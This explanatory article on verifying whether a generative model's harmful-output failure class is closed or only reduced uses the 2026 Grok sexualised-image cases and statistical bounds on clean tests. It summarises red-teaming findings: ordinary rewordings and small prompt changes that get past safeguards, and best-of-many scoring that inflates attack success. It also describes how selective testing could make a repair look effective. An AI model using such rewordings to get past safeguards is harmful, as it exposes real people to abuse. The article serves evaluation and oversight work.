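# How to verify that a generative model's failure class has been closed and not merely reduced

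## What does it mean to close a failure class?

A generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request, called a prompt. The companies that run these models forbid some outputs, such as sexual images of real people, and put safeguards in place. Here, a safeguard is any measure that prevents harmful output: training the model to refuse, filtering prompts or finished images, limiting what an account can do, or removing a feature.

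When safeguards fail on a large enough scale, a regulator or court may issue a fix order, a binding or formal demand that the company stop its system from producing some category of harmful output. In 2026, authorities did this over sexualised images that people had made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. When the company later reports that it has fixed the problem, someone outside the company has to decide whether to believe it. But "fixed" has several meanings, and the company's claim can be true in one sense while the harmful outputs continue.

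### One prompt, many answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) formalizes this procedure and notes that repeated calls with the same prompt generally give different answers. Image generators usually start from random noise, so their outputs also vary for the same prompt.

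A prompt has a probability of failing rather than a fixed outcome. If a prompt produces a forbidden output once in a thousand tries on average, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly see a refusal and record a pass. A hundred tries give about a 10% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and raising that chance to 95% takes roughly 3,000 tries.

Real models behave like this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five fairly small, openly available models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. The tests used 313 undisguised harmful requests from a public test set. Each model first gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable token, and then 10,000 randomly drawn answers per request. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer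 rose from 1.6% in the first round to 74.0% in the second. For Olmo-3-7B, which had the lowest share of the five models in both rounds, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

The second set of figures is less certain than it looks. Some of the rise may come from the switch to random drawing, and some from the grader, the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Angell and colleagues used a program. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would, given 10,000 answers per request, flag about 63% of requests that never failed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports success rates of 50%, 80% and 100% from three graders on a test of 50 unaltered requests with 100 answers each. Some of the flagged answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Still, all three graders found much more failure after 100 answers than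 after one.

The number of repeats needed depends on what the tester wants to know. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single try misclassifies 7.6% of prompts and recommends at least three tries per prompt. Three tries are enough to learn how a model usually responds to a prompt, but they would catch a failure that occurs once in a thousand tries only about 0.3% of the time.

### The model and the system around it

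Almost all members of the public use a model as part of a system, which also includes the filters on its inputs and outputs, the app or website, and the rules about who may do what with which account. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, similarly describes models as components that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become AI systems.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, shows how much safeguards outside the image generator can contribute to preventing forbidden images. A first check refuses some requests before they reach the generator. A separate monitoring model then inspects the text and images that go into the generator, and the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts that its staff had designed to elicit forbidden images. In the sexual category, 10.4% of the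 prompts led to a harmless image, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% ended with a forbidden image that the user would have seen. The 0.52% measures the generator and its filters together, so it doesn't show how often the generator would produce forbidden images with the filters off.

One model can also be part of several systems. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada under the country's private-sector privacy law, lists three ways to reach Grok, each with its own features. By xAI's account, it put new blocks on one of them on 8 January 2026 and on the other two on 14 January, so for six days, whether xAI had fixed the failure depended on how a user reached Grok.

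Testing the model alone can make a product look less safe or safer than it is. A model that would draw anything may have a good filter that blocks its harmful outputs, while a carefully trained model may be reachable through a route where somebody forgot the filter. Red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail, is meant to address this. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, says the practice goes beyond testing the model by imitating real attacks on the complete product.

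### Instances and the class

A failure class is a category of harmful output, regardless of which prompt produced it. One example is sexualised images of identifiable people who did not consent. If a complaint file lists forty prompts that produced such images, those are only instances of the class.

Nazeri and colleagues also start their mathematics with a set of undesired responses, which they define without reference to the prompt. Nobody could list every response in such a set, so they use a grader to decide whether a given response belongs to it.

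Companies under pressure tend to base their repairs on prompts, because those are what they have. In June 2026 the British security company Mindgard showed the BBC that ChatGPT would produce sexualised and violent images. OpenAI responded, in the BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, that it had added safeguards "against this type of prompt". TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, small changes to the request could still produce disturbing images. The press statement is weak evidence of what OpenAI's engineers did, and the claim about what still worked is Mindgard's own. But a repair that recognises one type of prompt may not block other types, which a determined user will try next.

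Users can also trigger a remaining failure without trying to. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt at trickery, and estimated how likely each version was to get a harmful answer. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, it was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A company that tested only the original wording would have had good reason to think the model was safe on that request, but a user who happened to use the worst rewording would probably have got a harmful answer within a few tries.

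Blocking the reported prompts fixes the failure on those prompts and perhaps on similar ones. That may be a sensible immediate response, but it is weak evidence that the class is closed, because the class also includes all the failing prompts that the people who made the repair did not know about.

### Reduced, bounded, closed

When a company says that it has dealt with a failure class, it may be making any of three claims.

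- **Reduced**: the failure rate on some set of requests is lower than before.
- **Bounded**: the failure rate on a stated set of requests is below a stated figure, with stated confidence. An example would be "below 0.1% of these requests, with 95% confidence", where the confidence is needed because testers only ever see a sample.
- **Closed**: no request that a user can make produces the failure, or none within a stated effort.

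Let *q(x)* be the share of requests that take the form *x*, and *p(x)* the probability that the system fails on *x*. The failure rate is then the average *R* = Σ *q(x)* · *p(x)*, summed over all the requests in the set. "Reduced" means that *R* went down, and "bounded" means that *R* lies under some ceiling. "Closed", in its strict form, means that *p(x)* is zero for every *x*, including requests that nobody has thought of yet, so it is a condition on each request rather than on the average.

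Suppose a service receives a million requests a day that come near the failure class. At a failure rate of 2%, it produces 20,000 forbidden outputs daily. Lowering the rate to 0.02% is a hundredfold improvement, but the service still fails 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year. The failure class can accurately be called reduced, or bounded below 0.05%, but not closed. Even much lower rates don't eliminate the problem at this volume. Angell and colleagues point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, still produce one harmful output daily, on average.

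If a journalist finds one of the 200, that single example is enough to refute "closed" in its strict form. It doesn't refute the other two claims, because both allow for some failures. If a company replies that the rate is down 99%, and the journalist replies that the failure still happens, both are right, but they are talking about different claims. Quite a lot of public argument over AI safeguards seems to go this way.

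An average also hides how failures are distributed across requests. The 0.02% could mean that every request has a one-in-5,000 chance of failing. It could also mean that 200 of a day's million requests use a phrasing that always fails, while the rest are safe. In the second case, the average stays low only as long as few people use that phrasing. If it spreads and 20,000 of the next day's million requests use it, the failure rate goes back to 2% even though the company has changed nothing.

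The choice of denominator matters too. Prevalence is the share of all outputs in real use that belong to the failure class. If the same service answers 100 million requests a day in total, its 200 failures are a prevalence of 0.0002%. That sounds much better than 0.02%, but both percentages describe the same 200 outputs.

In March 2026, X, the social media company through which much of the Grok material spread, told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner answered that it was unclear what total X had halved, and that users could still make and share such images. The first objection challenges the claim that violations were reduced, because without the original total we can't tell how many remain. The second counts against X only if the standard is "closed", which X had not claimed to meet.

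OpenAI's image test is more careful. Forbidden images were shown for 0.52% of prompts in the sexual category, compared with 2.07% for the previous version on the same prompts, a fourfold drop. OpenAI reports that none of its differences in forbidden images shown reached statistical significance. It doesn't give the number of prompts in the category, but all the percentages fit a set of 193 (or a multiple of that), so the drop could be from four images to one. Even a reduction can therefore be hard to establish once failures are rare. OpenAI also limits its findings to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and the configuration it tested, and warns that the rates are not representative of ordinary traffic.

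Figures like these are often called attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts in a test that produced the failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a rate is best understood as an estimate of an average, and that it means little until the testers have specified what counts as success, which distribution of requests they have in mind, and under what conditions they ran the attempts. The paper criticizes a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method was scored on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, and the second on a single answer. A request that produces the failure 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing it at least once in 392 tries. A company could make a repair look effective in the same way, by counting the best of many tries before the repair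 and single tries after it, even if every number it reported were accurate.

Red teaming can also provide what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", which is an example of a failure without an estimate of its rate. One example is enough to refute the strict form of "closed". No finite number of clean attempts can confirm that form, because the next attempt could still fail, and sampled models rarely give any output a probability of exactly zero.

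That leaves the weaker form, "none within a stated effort", which testers can partly check. A company might claim that five skilled testers with ordinary paid accounts and 200 hours between them could not produce the failure. An outsider can repeat that exercise. But someone who succeeds after 2,000 hours has not refuted the claim, so whoever accepts it has to decide beforehand how much effort the people they are worried about will put in.

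## What have authorities ordered, and how did they check?

In late December 2025, xAI added a button that let users edit pictures on X with Grok, including pictures other people had posted. Within days, users were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people, some of them children. Most of this happened through the @Grok account, which answers users in public threads. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. xAI and X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they began to investigate on 28 December, and that on 8 January 2026 xAI blocked requests for such pictures on the @Grok account and limited image generation there to paying subscribers. On 14 January, xAI extended the blocks to the other ways of reaching Grok.

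The companies' lawyers gave other dates in a case before the Amsterdam District Court. According to the judgment (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026), they wrote that xAI had strengthened its safeguards for images of minors around 4 January, and that strict limits on pictures of real people in revealing clothes had applied worldwide since "at least 20 January". The two accounts may be compatible, because "at least" leaves room for an earlier date. But a tester needs to know when the repair was complete on each route. A forbidden picture made on grok.com on 12 January wouldn't show that the repair had failed, because by xAI's account it hadn't reached the website yet.

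On 14 January, X announced measures to stop people from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Two days later, The Guardian reported that it had turned photographs of fully clothed, real women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and that it could post such material on X with no sign of moderation. The announcement could still have been accurate, because it covered only image editing through one account. But the failure class remained open, because it includes sexualised videos of real people as well as still pictures.

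Reuters ran its own re-test of Grok and reported the results in February. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users stated outright that the people shown had not consented. An image generator usually can't tell whether the person in a photograph has agreed to the edit, but a company can't use that uncertainty as an excuse when the user has said in the request that the person didn't consent.

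### Brazil: tests by the regulator

Brazil's federal prosecutors (MPF), national consumer secretariat (Senacon) and data protection authority (ANPD) handled the matter together. Erika Hilton, a member of Congress, had complained to ANPD, as had a consumer institute and a children's rights organisation. By then ANPD's inspectors were already testing Grok.

ANPD (2026), a technical note, describes how inspectors tested whether Grok would supply sexualised pictures of third parties. Between 9 and 16 January, they used the free versions at grok.com and grokimagine.ai. The source pictures were of a member of their own staff, and they used no pictures of children, real or synthetic.

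In the first round, on grok.com, the inspectors asked for explicit pictures of a particular person without uploading a photograph. Grok generated the pictures but blurred them, blocked the download, and refused follow-up requests. The inspectors got similar results in both parts of the site they tried.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the rule forbids generating the picture or only showing it to the user. In the image test described above, OpenAI counted a failure only when the user would have seen the forbidden picture, so by that rule a blurred picture is probably a success for the safeguards. Under the stricter rule, Grok failed. The Brazilian authorities later demanded that X prevent Grok from generating such images, which suggests they meant the stricter rule, though a company could dispute that.

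A second difficulty is that, by xAI's account, the new blocks reached grok.com on 14 January, in the middle of the test period, so some of the inspectors' results describe the system before the repair. A third is that the inspectors tested grokimagine.ai, which is on neither the Canadian nor the Dutch authority's list of ways to reach Grok. If someone other than xAI runs that site, its outputs are weak evidence about xAI's safeguards.

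On 20 January, MPF, Senacon and ANPD sent a joint recommendation to X's Brazilian company. They wrote that the measures X had announced and carried out had proved insufficient when ANPD's inspectors tested them. They told X to act immediately to prevent Grok from generating images, video or audio that sexualise children, or sexualise identifiable adults without their permission. The measures had to cover every plan, version and mode of Grok. They also gave X at most 30 days to set up procedures for finding and deleting such material already on the platform.

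The authorities also told X to enforce its existing rules against non-consensual nudity and child sexual exploitation, and thereby to demonstrate that it had no systemic failure in dealing with the mass circulation of such content. This demand is harder to satisfy than the others because the burden of proof is on the company, which has to show that a failure does not exist.

ANPD had reason to want more than assurances. In an earlier inquiry into how X used personal data to train Grok, X had reported that its safety team rated the overall security risks as minimal. The safeguards X described at the time were for text. ANPD contrasted that rating with the mass production of sexualised images that followed. The rating may have been fair for the product X's staff examined, but they had not examined one that could edit anybody's photograph.

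X replied to the recommendation by describing what it had done and, according to Firstpost, said it had deleted thousands of posts. Deletions help the people in the pictures, but they are poor evidence of a repair because each deleted post is a failure that has already happened. A company would be just as likely to delete thousands of posts if its system had stopped making such images in January as if the system were still making them and moderators were removing them.

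The authorities rejected the reply on 11 February. Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation, summarises their reasons. X had provided no evidence, technical documentation or monitoring mechanisms to show that its measures worked. Preliminary tests also indicated that sexualised content involving children and non-consenting adults was still being produced and shared. ANPD had used no images of children in its January tests, so the finding about children must come from later tests or other material. Digital Policy Alert does not report how many attempts the preliminary tests included, so the tests can show that failures persisted but not how often they occurred.

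This time ANPD and Senacon issued an order. X had to implement preventive measures immediately, again for all versions of Grok, and submit detailed documentation of their effectiveness within five business days. (Firstpost describes the five days as the deadline for complying with the whole order.) A company can run thousands of automated attempts in that time, but X would have had to decide which attempts to run and what result to present as sufficient, since the demand for proof of "effectiveness" doesn't specify either.

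The prosecutors also required X to report every month on its efforts against non-consensual deepfakes, including figures on deleted content and suspended accounts. These figures have the same weakness as the thousands of deleted posts. If deletions fall, Grok may be producing fewer forbidden images, or X may be looking for them less carefully. The prosecutors would need an independent estimate of how many such images exist to know which. All three authorities kept their own investigations open and warned that X could face fines or court action if it didn't comply.

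### The Netherlands: one video

In the Netherlands, the check came from Offlimits, a private foundation that works against online sexual abuse. It took xAI and two X companies to court in summary proceedings, a fast procedure that ends in a provisional decision. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, reports that Offlimits had concluded that regulators were moving too slowly to keep pace with the harm.

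Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February and demanded that they stop generating and distributing the images. It received no answer until after it served its summons on 24 February. On 6 March, the companies' lawyers replied that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok in its current form permitted non-consensual intimate images of real people or child sexual abuse material.

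The two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits said that its own tests still produced such material, but gave no details. The lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results, so that their clients could investigate and add safeguards where necessary. Engineers need these details to reproduce the failure. But the company can then block only the listed prompts, so the tester has to find new ones to learn whether the rest of the failure class has changed.

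Offlimits used Grok again later that day, after the meeting, and two days later it sent the companies examples of the results. One was a video, made from a photograph of a real person, that showed them in a sexualised context. The companies did not dispute that Grok had made it without checking for consent.

The court found that this video was enough to cast doubt on the companies' denial. It considered it plausible that Grok could still be used to make non-consensual undressing images, and held that the companies had failed to show in concrete terms that their measures worked. (The judgment is inconsistent about the date of the companies' denial. The statement of facts quotes it from the letter of 6 March, while the reasoning places it on 9 March, the day of the video.)

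Offlimits had made the stronger claim that anyone could still easily make illegal images, with a free or a paid account. One video can't establish that because it doesn't give a failure rate. Offlimits might have needed two attempts or two hundred. The court didn't have to settle this, because a single counterexample was enough to disprove the companies' claim.

The companies responded by repeating the prompts that Offlimits had used on 9 March, and the version of Grok built into X refused them. These refusals don't directly rebut Offlimits' result, because they could often occur even if nothing had changed. If a prompt produces the failure one time in five, a single repeat has an 80% chance of not producing it. xAI may also have changed a safeguard in the meantime, and the refusals would then be evidence that it had fixed the failure for at least those prompts. Testing the version built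 into X doesn't show how the website or the app would respond.

The court called the re-run insufficient to remove the doubts, though it did not go into probabilities. It gave weight to the companies' statement that they had not tried prompts that mention the ages of minors, because that is illegal. The court found this hard to reconcile with their confident assertion that no prompt could make Grok produce child sexual abuse material. A legal obstacle may be a good reason not to run a test, but a company that hasn't run the test can't claim to know what the result would have been.

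The companies' case had a plainer contradiction. They claimed that their safeguards made it impossible for Grok to respond to requests for child sexual abuse material, but they also argued that guaranteeing 100% compliance was technically impossible. Either claim could be defended on its own, and the second is close to the point in section 1 that sampled models rarely give any output a probability of exactly zero. But the court said that the combination by itself raised questions.

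It also asked why the January measures applied to Grok on X and to the chatbot on grok.com, but apparently not to the standalone app. The companies had told the Canadian Commissioner that the blocks covered the standalone product, which includes the app, so their lawyers may have left it out through loose drafting. Even so, a court can only assess the safeguards that a company describes.

The evidence about children was less clear. Offlimits submitted pictures of a girl it described as about 14. The court considered one picture clearly sexualised, though not explicitly nude, but could not establish the girl's age because she was not a real person. It did not decide the picture's legal status and found only that doubts about the safeguards remained here too.

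On 26 March, the court banned xAI from generating or distributing sexual images made by undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material there. It also banned the two X companies from offering Grok on X while Grok violated these bans, though the ban on the American company was narrower. Each of the three companies had to confirm to Offlimits in writing that it had complied, and explain how. A company owes €100,000 for each day it does not comply, up to €10 million.

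The companies argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The court replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them. The court also pointed out that the companies would owe no penalty if they had really made such images impossible, as they said.

The ban on undressing images protects people who live in the Netherlands, but Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives. Offlimits (2026), the winning party, concludes that xAI can no longer offer the function anywhere in the world. The court did not put it in those terms, but the conclusion seems right in practice, because Grok can't recognise Dutch residents and xAI can therefore protect them only by blocking the function for everyone.

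It is unclear whether the companies appealed or whether Offlimits has collected a penalty. The order contains no test for compliance. Offlimits can read the companies' written confirmation and repeat its own attempts, but if another video appears, the argument about what it proves could start again.

### Canada: half of what?

The Canadian Commissioner published findings on 11 June. The office relied on the companies' written statements and public sources, and it describes no tests of its own. The central question was therefore whether the companies could support their claims about themselves.

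Their main figure was X's claim, discussed in section 1, that its measures had cut violations by about half. X had not given the original total. If it was close to the 3 million images in eleven days that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had estimated, half would still be about 1.5 million.

On 8 January, xAI stopped non-paying users from generating images through the @Grok account. If that alone halved the number of requests, violations would also halve, even if Grok failed as often per request as before. Removing access is also a safeguard, and fewer victims are a real gain. But the lower count would not show whether the filters had improved, and violations could rise again if paying users sent more requests.

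The way of counting may also have changed. In the same weeks, xAI refined the programs it used to recognise forbidden content, and X gave its safety staff new guidance and training. If X counted violations using these programs and staff, the two totals it compared came from different graders. A better grader finds more violations, so the true number could have fallen by more than half. Without knowing how X counted, nobody outside the company can tell whether the figure overstates or understates the improvement.

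The Commissioner noted that xAI had provided no metrics to show that its actions on standalone Grok had worked. The Commissioner's office had also asked X and xAI for a breakdown of the harmful deepfakes that Grok had generated. X answered that, as of 6 March, it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce such a breakdown for the standalone product.

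Both answers show how little the companies could measure. The 126 posts are those that somebody in Canada saw and reported and that X then removed, which may be a small part of what Grok produced. On the standalone app and website, pictures are private unless the user shares a link, so few other people can see and report them. Only xAI has the access to count failures there, and it said it couldn't do so reliably, so it couldn't show even that they had decreased.

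In a privacy assessment that it updated in March, X wrote that the December incident showed that its incident response was effective. The Commissioner disagreed, noting that the companies had activated their crisis protocol on 28 December and then took more than ten days to introduce technical measures. xAI's assessment had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, much as X had rated Grok's risks as minimal in Brazil.

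The Commissioner made five recommendations. The companies should:

- suspend Grok's image generator on all their products immediately, until they could demonstrate that their safeguards were sufficient to prevent sexualised deepfakes;
- create a formal process, within six months, for anticipating privacy problems with image generators and other new products;
- provide a yearly audit by a qualified independent third party, covering all three ways of reaching Grok and including statistics on how well the safeguards work, until the issue was fully resolved;
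- document, also within six months, that they were regularly looking for deepfakes that got past the safeguards, rather than waiting for an incident;
- report within three months on work that xAI was considering, such as clearer warnings to users and more evaluations before release.

The companies rejected the suspension and accepted the other four. They disagreed with the Commissioner's conclusions, maintained that they were taking all reasonable steps, and argued that the new measures they listed made a suspension unwarranted. xAI said it had become better at recognising requests to remove or alter clothing and at detecting images of minors. It had also stopped non-paying users of the standalone product from generating images and videos in its dedicated image section, and limited how much they could generate in the chat.

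The Commissioner welcomed the measures but saw no demonstration that they worked. The companies had written that the safeguards "will improve" their ability to detect problems, and that xAI "aims to improve" its prevention over time. The Commissioner emphasized these phrases when quoting them because they describe intentions. The Commissioner called the complaint well-founded and not resolved.

The refusal to suspend matters more than the count of four out of five suggests. The Commissioner's proposal would have suspended the companies' image generator until they produced the missing evidence, which would have given them a strong reason to produce it. Under the arrangement they accepted, the generator keeps running while they collect evidence, and the people whose photographs users upload bear the risk. A suspension would also have taken the tool away from the many users who do nothing wrong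 with it. The Commissioner accepted that the companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image generator, but not one that makes sexualised deepfakes of real people without their consent.

The companies promised quarterly reports with statistics, metrics and corroborating evidence on how well their safeguards work. If they received the findings on the day of publication, their six-month deadlines fall around 11 December 2026. The yearly audit would be the first check in Canada by someone other than the company or a journalist, and its value will depend on what the auditor is allowed to test.

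### Proceedings without a result

Other cases had produced no finding on whether xAI's repair worked. On 14 October 2026, Ofcom, the British media regulator, said it had gathered extensive evidence about X and would decide whether the company had complied with its duties. If it suspects a breach, it will issue a provisional view, to which X can respond before the final decision. CNA adds that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had introduced measures to prevent users in the UK from generating, viewing or sharing pornographic content on standalone Grok. The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission began an investigation in February. In the United States, three teenagers from Tennessee and the city of Baltimore filed civil suits in March. Minnesota has banned AI-generated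 fake nudes, and xAI is challenging the ban as unconstitutional. Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026) reports that a federal judge left the ban in force while the case continues.

Some of these cases may end without establishing whether Grok still produces the images. Ofcom says it is asking how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users can report it, and how X decided on the reports it received. X could have handled all three well or badly regardless of whether Grok's filters worked.

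### Who had to prove what

| | Brazil | Netherlands | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested Grok | The data protection authority | Offlimits, the claimant | Nobody on the Commissioner's behalf |
| What the companies offered | A list of measures, deleted posts | A description of safeguards, a re-run of Offlimits' prompts | A fall of about half, a list of safeguards |
| What the authority found missing | Evidence, documentation, monitoring | Concrete proof that the measures worked | A baseline, any figures for standalone Grok |
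| What the authority did | Ordered proof within five business days | Imposed bans with daily penalties | Called the matter unresolved, asked for audits |

What the companies had to prove depended largely on what they claimed. In Amsterdam they said that the failure was impossible, so Offlimits needed only one video to counter the claim. If they had said that Grok fails on fewer than one in 10,000 such requests, one video would not have refuted it, and Offlimits would have needed a large test to challenge it. In Canada, X claimed only a reduction, which no single image can refute, so the Commissioner had to ask for the numbers behind it. In Brazil, X seems to have reported mainly on its own activity, which the authorities could accept as true and still find irrelevant.

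Someone outside the company can test Grok and show the failures that result, but can't see how many requests Grok receives or how often it fails on them. The company can see at least the requests. So it makes sense to let an outsider raise doubt with an example and then require the company to answer it with data, which is roughly what the Dutch court did. This approach fails if the company can't supply reliable figures, as happened when the Canadian Commissioner asked xAI about its standalone product.

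The three authorities demanded prevention, but none said what evidence would have satisfied it. They set no failure rate, number of attempts or amount of effort at which they would accept that the class was closed. Ofcom has taken a different approach in a separate matter, X's handling of hate and terror content. X committed to reviewing users' reports within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Ofcom receives quarterly data and is checking it against its own tests. X's first report met both targets, a claim that Ofcom can confirm or refute. But the targets measure how fast X reviews reports, and Ofcom says it still has concerns about how effectively X takes illegal content down.

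## How much does a clean test prove?

Suppose one of these authorities had ordered the company to try 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests. The grader finds no failures, and the company reports a failure rate of 0%, which is accurate for those 520 answers. But the authority wants to know how often the system fails on such requests in general, and that rate can be well above zero.

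### The rule of three

Let *p* be the true failure rate on some set of prompts. A tester draws *n* prompts at random from the set and collects one answer to each. Each answer passes with probability 1 − *p*, so if the answers are independent, all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At a true rate of 1%, 520 attempts all pass only 0.5% of the time, so a clean test is a good reason to reject that rate. At 0.1%, they all pass 59% of the time, so a clean test is no surprise. In between is the rate at which a clean test has a probability of exactly 5%. This is the upper confidence bound at 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result:

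(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 520 prompts the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised it among doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeats the rule for surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, and recommends it for more than 30 patients.

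By the same rule, 3,000 clean prompts bound the rate at 0.1%. That still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many prompts.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, but it is easily misread as an estimate. A system with no failures in 520 attempts may have a true rate of 0.5% or of zero, and the result starts to look implausible only if the true rate is above 0.57%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises people who use the rule of three as a measure of risk, partly because combining several such figures compounds their pessimism. An authority that added up the bounds for ten kinds of forbidden image would get an implausibly high total.

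If the test does find failures, the Clopper-Pearson method gives the exact bound. For *x* failures in *n* attempts, the upper bound is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed from *k* = 0 to *x*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* attempts fail. With no failures, only the first term remains, which gives the equation above. One failure in 520 raises the bound from 0.57% to 0.91%. Some analysts also want a lower bound and split the 5% between the two ends. Nazeri and colleagues use this two-sided version, which would put the upper bound for a clean 520-prompt test at 0.71%. A company should therefore say which version it used.

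A small sample gives a high upper bound, as in OpenAI's image test. If the sexual category had 193 prompts and one of them ended in a forbidden image, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.4%, which is higher than the 2.07% OpenAI measured for the previous version.

The usual formula for error bars doesn't work for a clean result. It estimates the standard error as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the observed failure rate and *n* is the number of prompts, so when *s* is zero the estimate is zero, whatever the value of *n*. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues more broadly against these error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and recommends exact or Bayesian intervals.

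### How often does a faulty system pass?

An authority that accepts a clean test as proof should know how often a faulty system would also test clean. The table applies the formula to four test sizes.

| Prompts, all clean | Upper bound (95%) | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | under 0.1% | 5% | 74% |
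| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses "false-certification probability" for the chance that a system that still fails gets through a test with no failures. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts, and a system that fails once in a thousand requests would pass it 12% of the time. Keeping that probability below 5% for the same system takes 2,995 prompts, and below 1% takes 4,603.

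These figures assume a single test. Suppose the company may try three times, with 520 freshly drawn prompts each time, and submits the first clean result. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, each test has a 41% chance of finding at least one failure. The chance that all three do is only 7%, so the company has a 93% chance of getting a clean result. It can submit that result without saying anything false, by leaving out the earlier failed tests. To keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5% with three tries, each test would need about 4,080 prompts instead of 2,995.

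A company can also reach this point in good faith if it runs a test, repairs the two failures it finds, and tests again. It can reasonably say that the first result describes a system that no longer exists. But if the repair only blocked the two prompts that failed, the system is nearly the same as before, and the second test is mostly another chance to pass by luck. A bad repair can also make a program less reliable by an unknown amount, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They see only one way to become confident in a repair, which is to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the repair. So a company should restart its count after each change, and an authority should ask to see every test, including the failed ones.

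A test can also reject a good system, an error that Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, distinguish from accepting a bad one. Suppose the permitted failure rate is 0.1% and a company's system fails only 0.01% of the time. It would still fail a 3,000-prompt test that allows no failures 26% of the time, and the company would have a fair reason to ask for another try. A larger test that allows a few failures avoids most of these rejections. A test of about 7,750 prompts that allows up to three failures also bounds the rate at 0.1%, and the same system would pass it 99% of the time. However, it requires more than twice as many prompts, and the authority would have to explain in public why it accepted three forbidden images.

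### Showing that a repair lowered the rate

A company that claims a reduction has to compare the failure rates of two systems. This usually takes more prompts than showing that one system's rate is below some figure, because chance affects both systems' failure counts.

If a system failed on 1% of requests before a repair and fails on 0.5% now, a tester using 520 prompts should expect about five failures before the repair and two or three after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kaur simulated this comparison and found that it detects the improvement only 22.6% of the time. Statisticians call this percentage the test's power and usually aim for 80%, which here requires about 3,679 prompts before the repair and as many after it. The figure rises to 4,670 each if the test must also detect whether the repair made things worse.

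By contrast, 299 clean prompts are enough to bound a single system's failure rate at 1%. A test can therefore be large enough to support a claim that the failure rate is bounded but much too small to support a claim that it has been reduced.

Larger improvements take fewer prompts to demonstrate. By the standard formula, a drop from 1% to 0.1% requires about 830 prompts before and another 830 after. Kaur chose a halving because, by Kaur's account, it is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. X also claimed a halving in Canada. A company that has really dealt with a failure class should be able to show much more than a halving, so requiring several thousand prompts mainly burdens companies with modest improvements to report.

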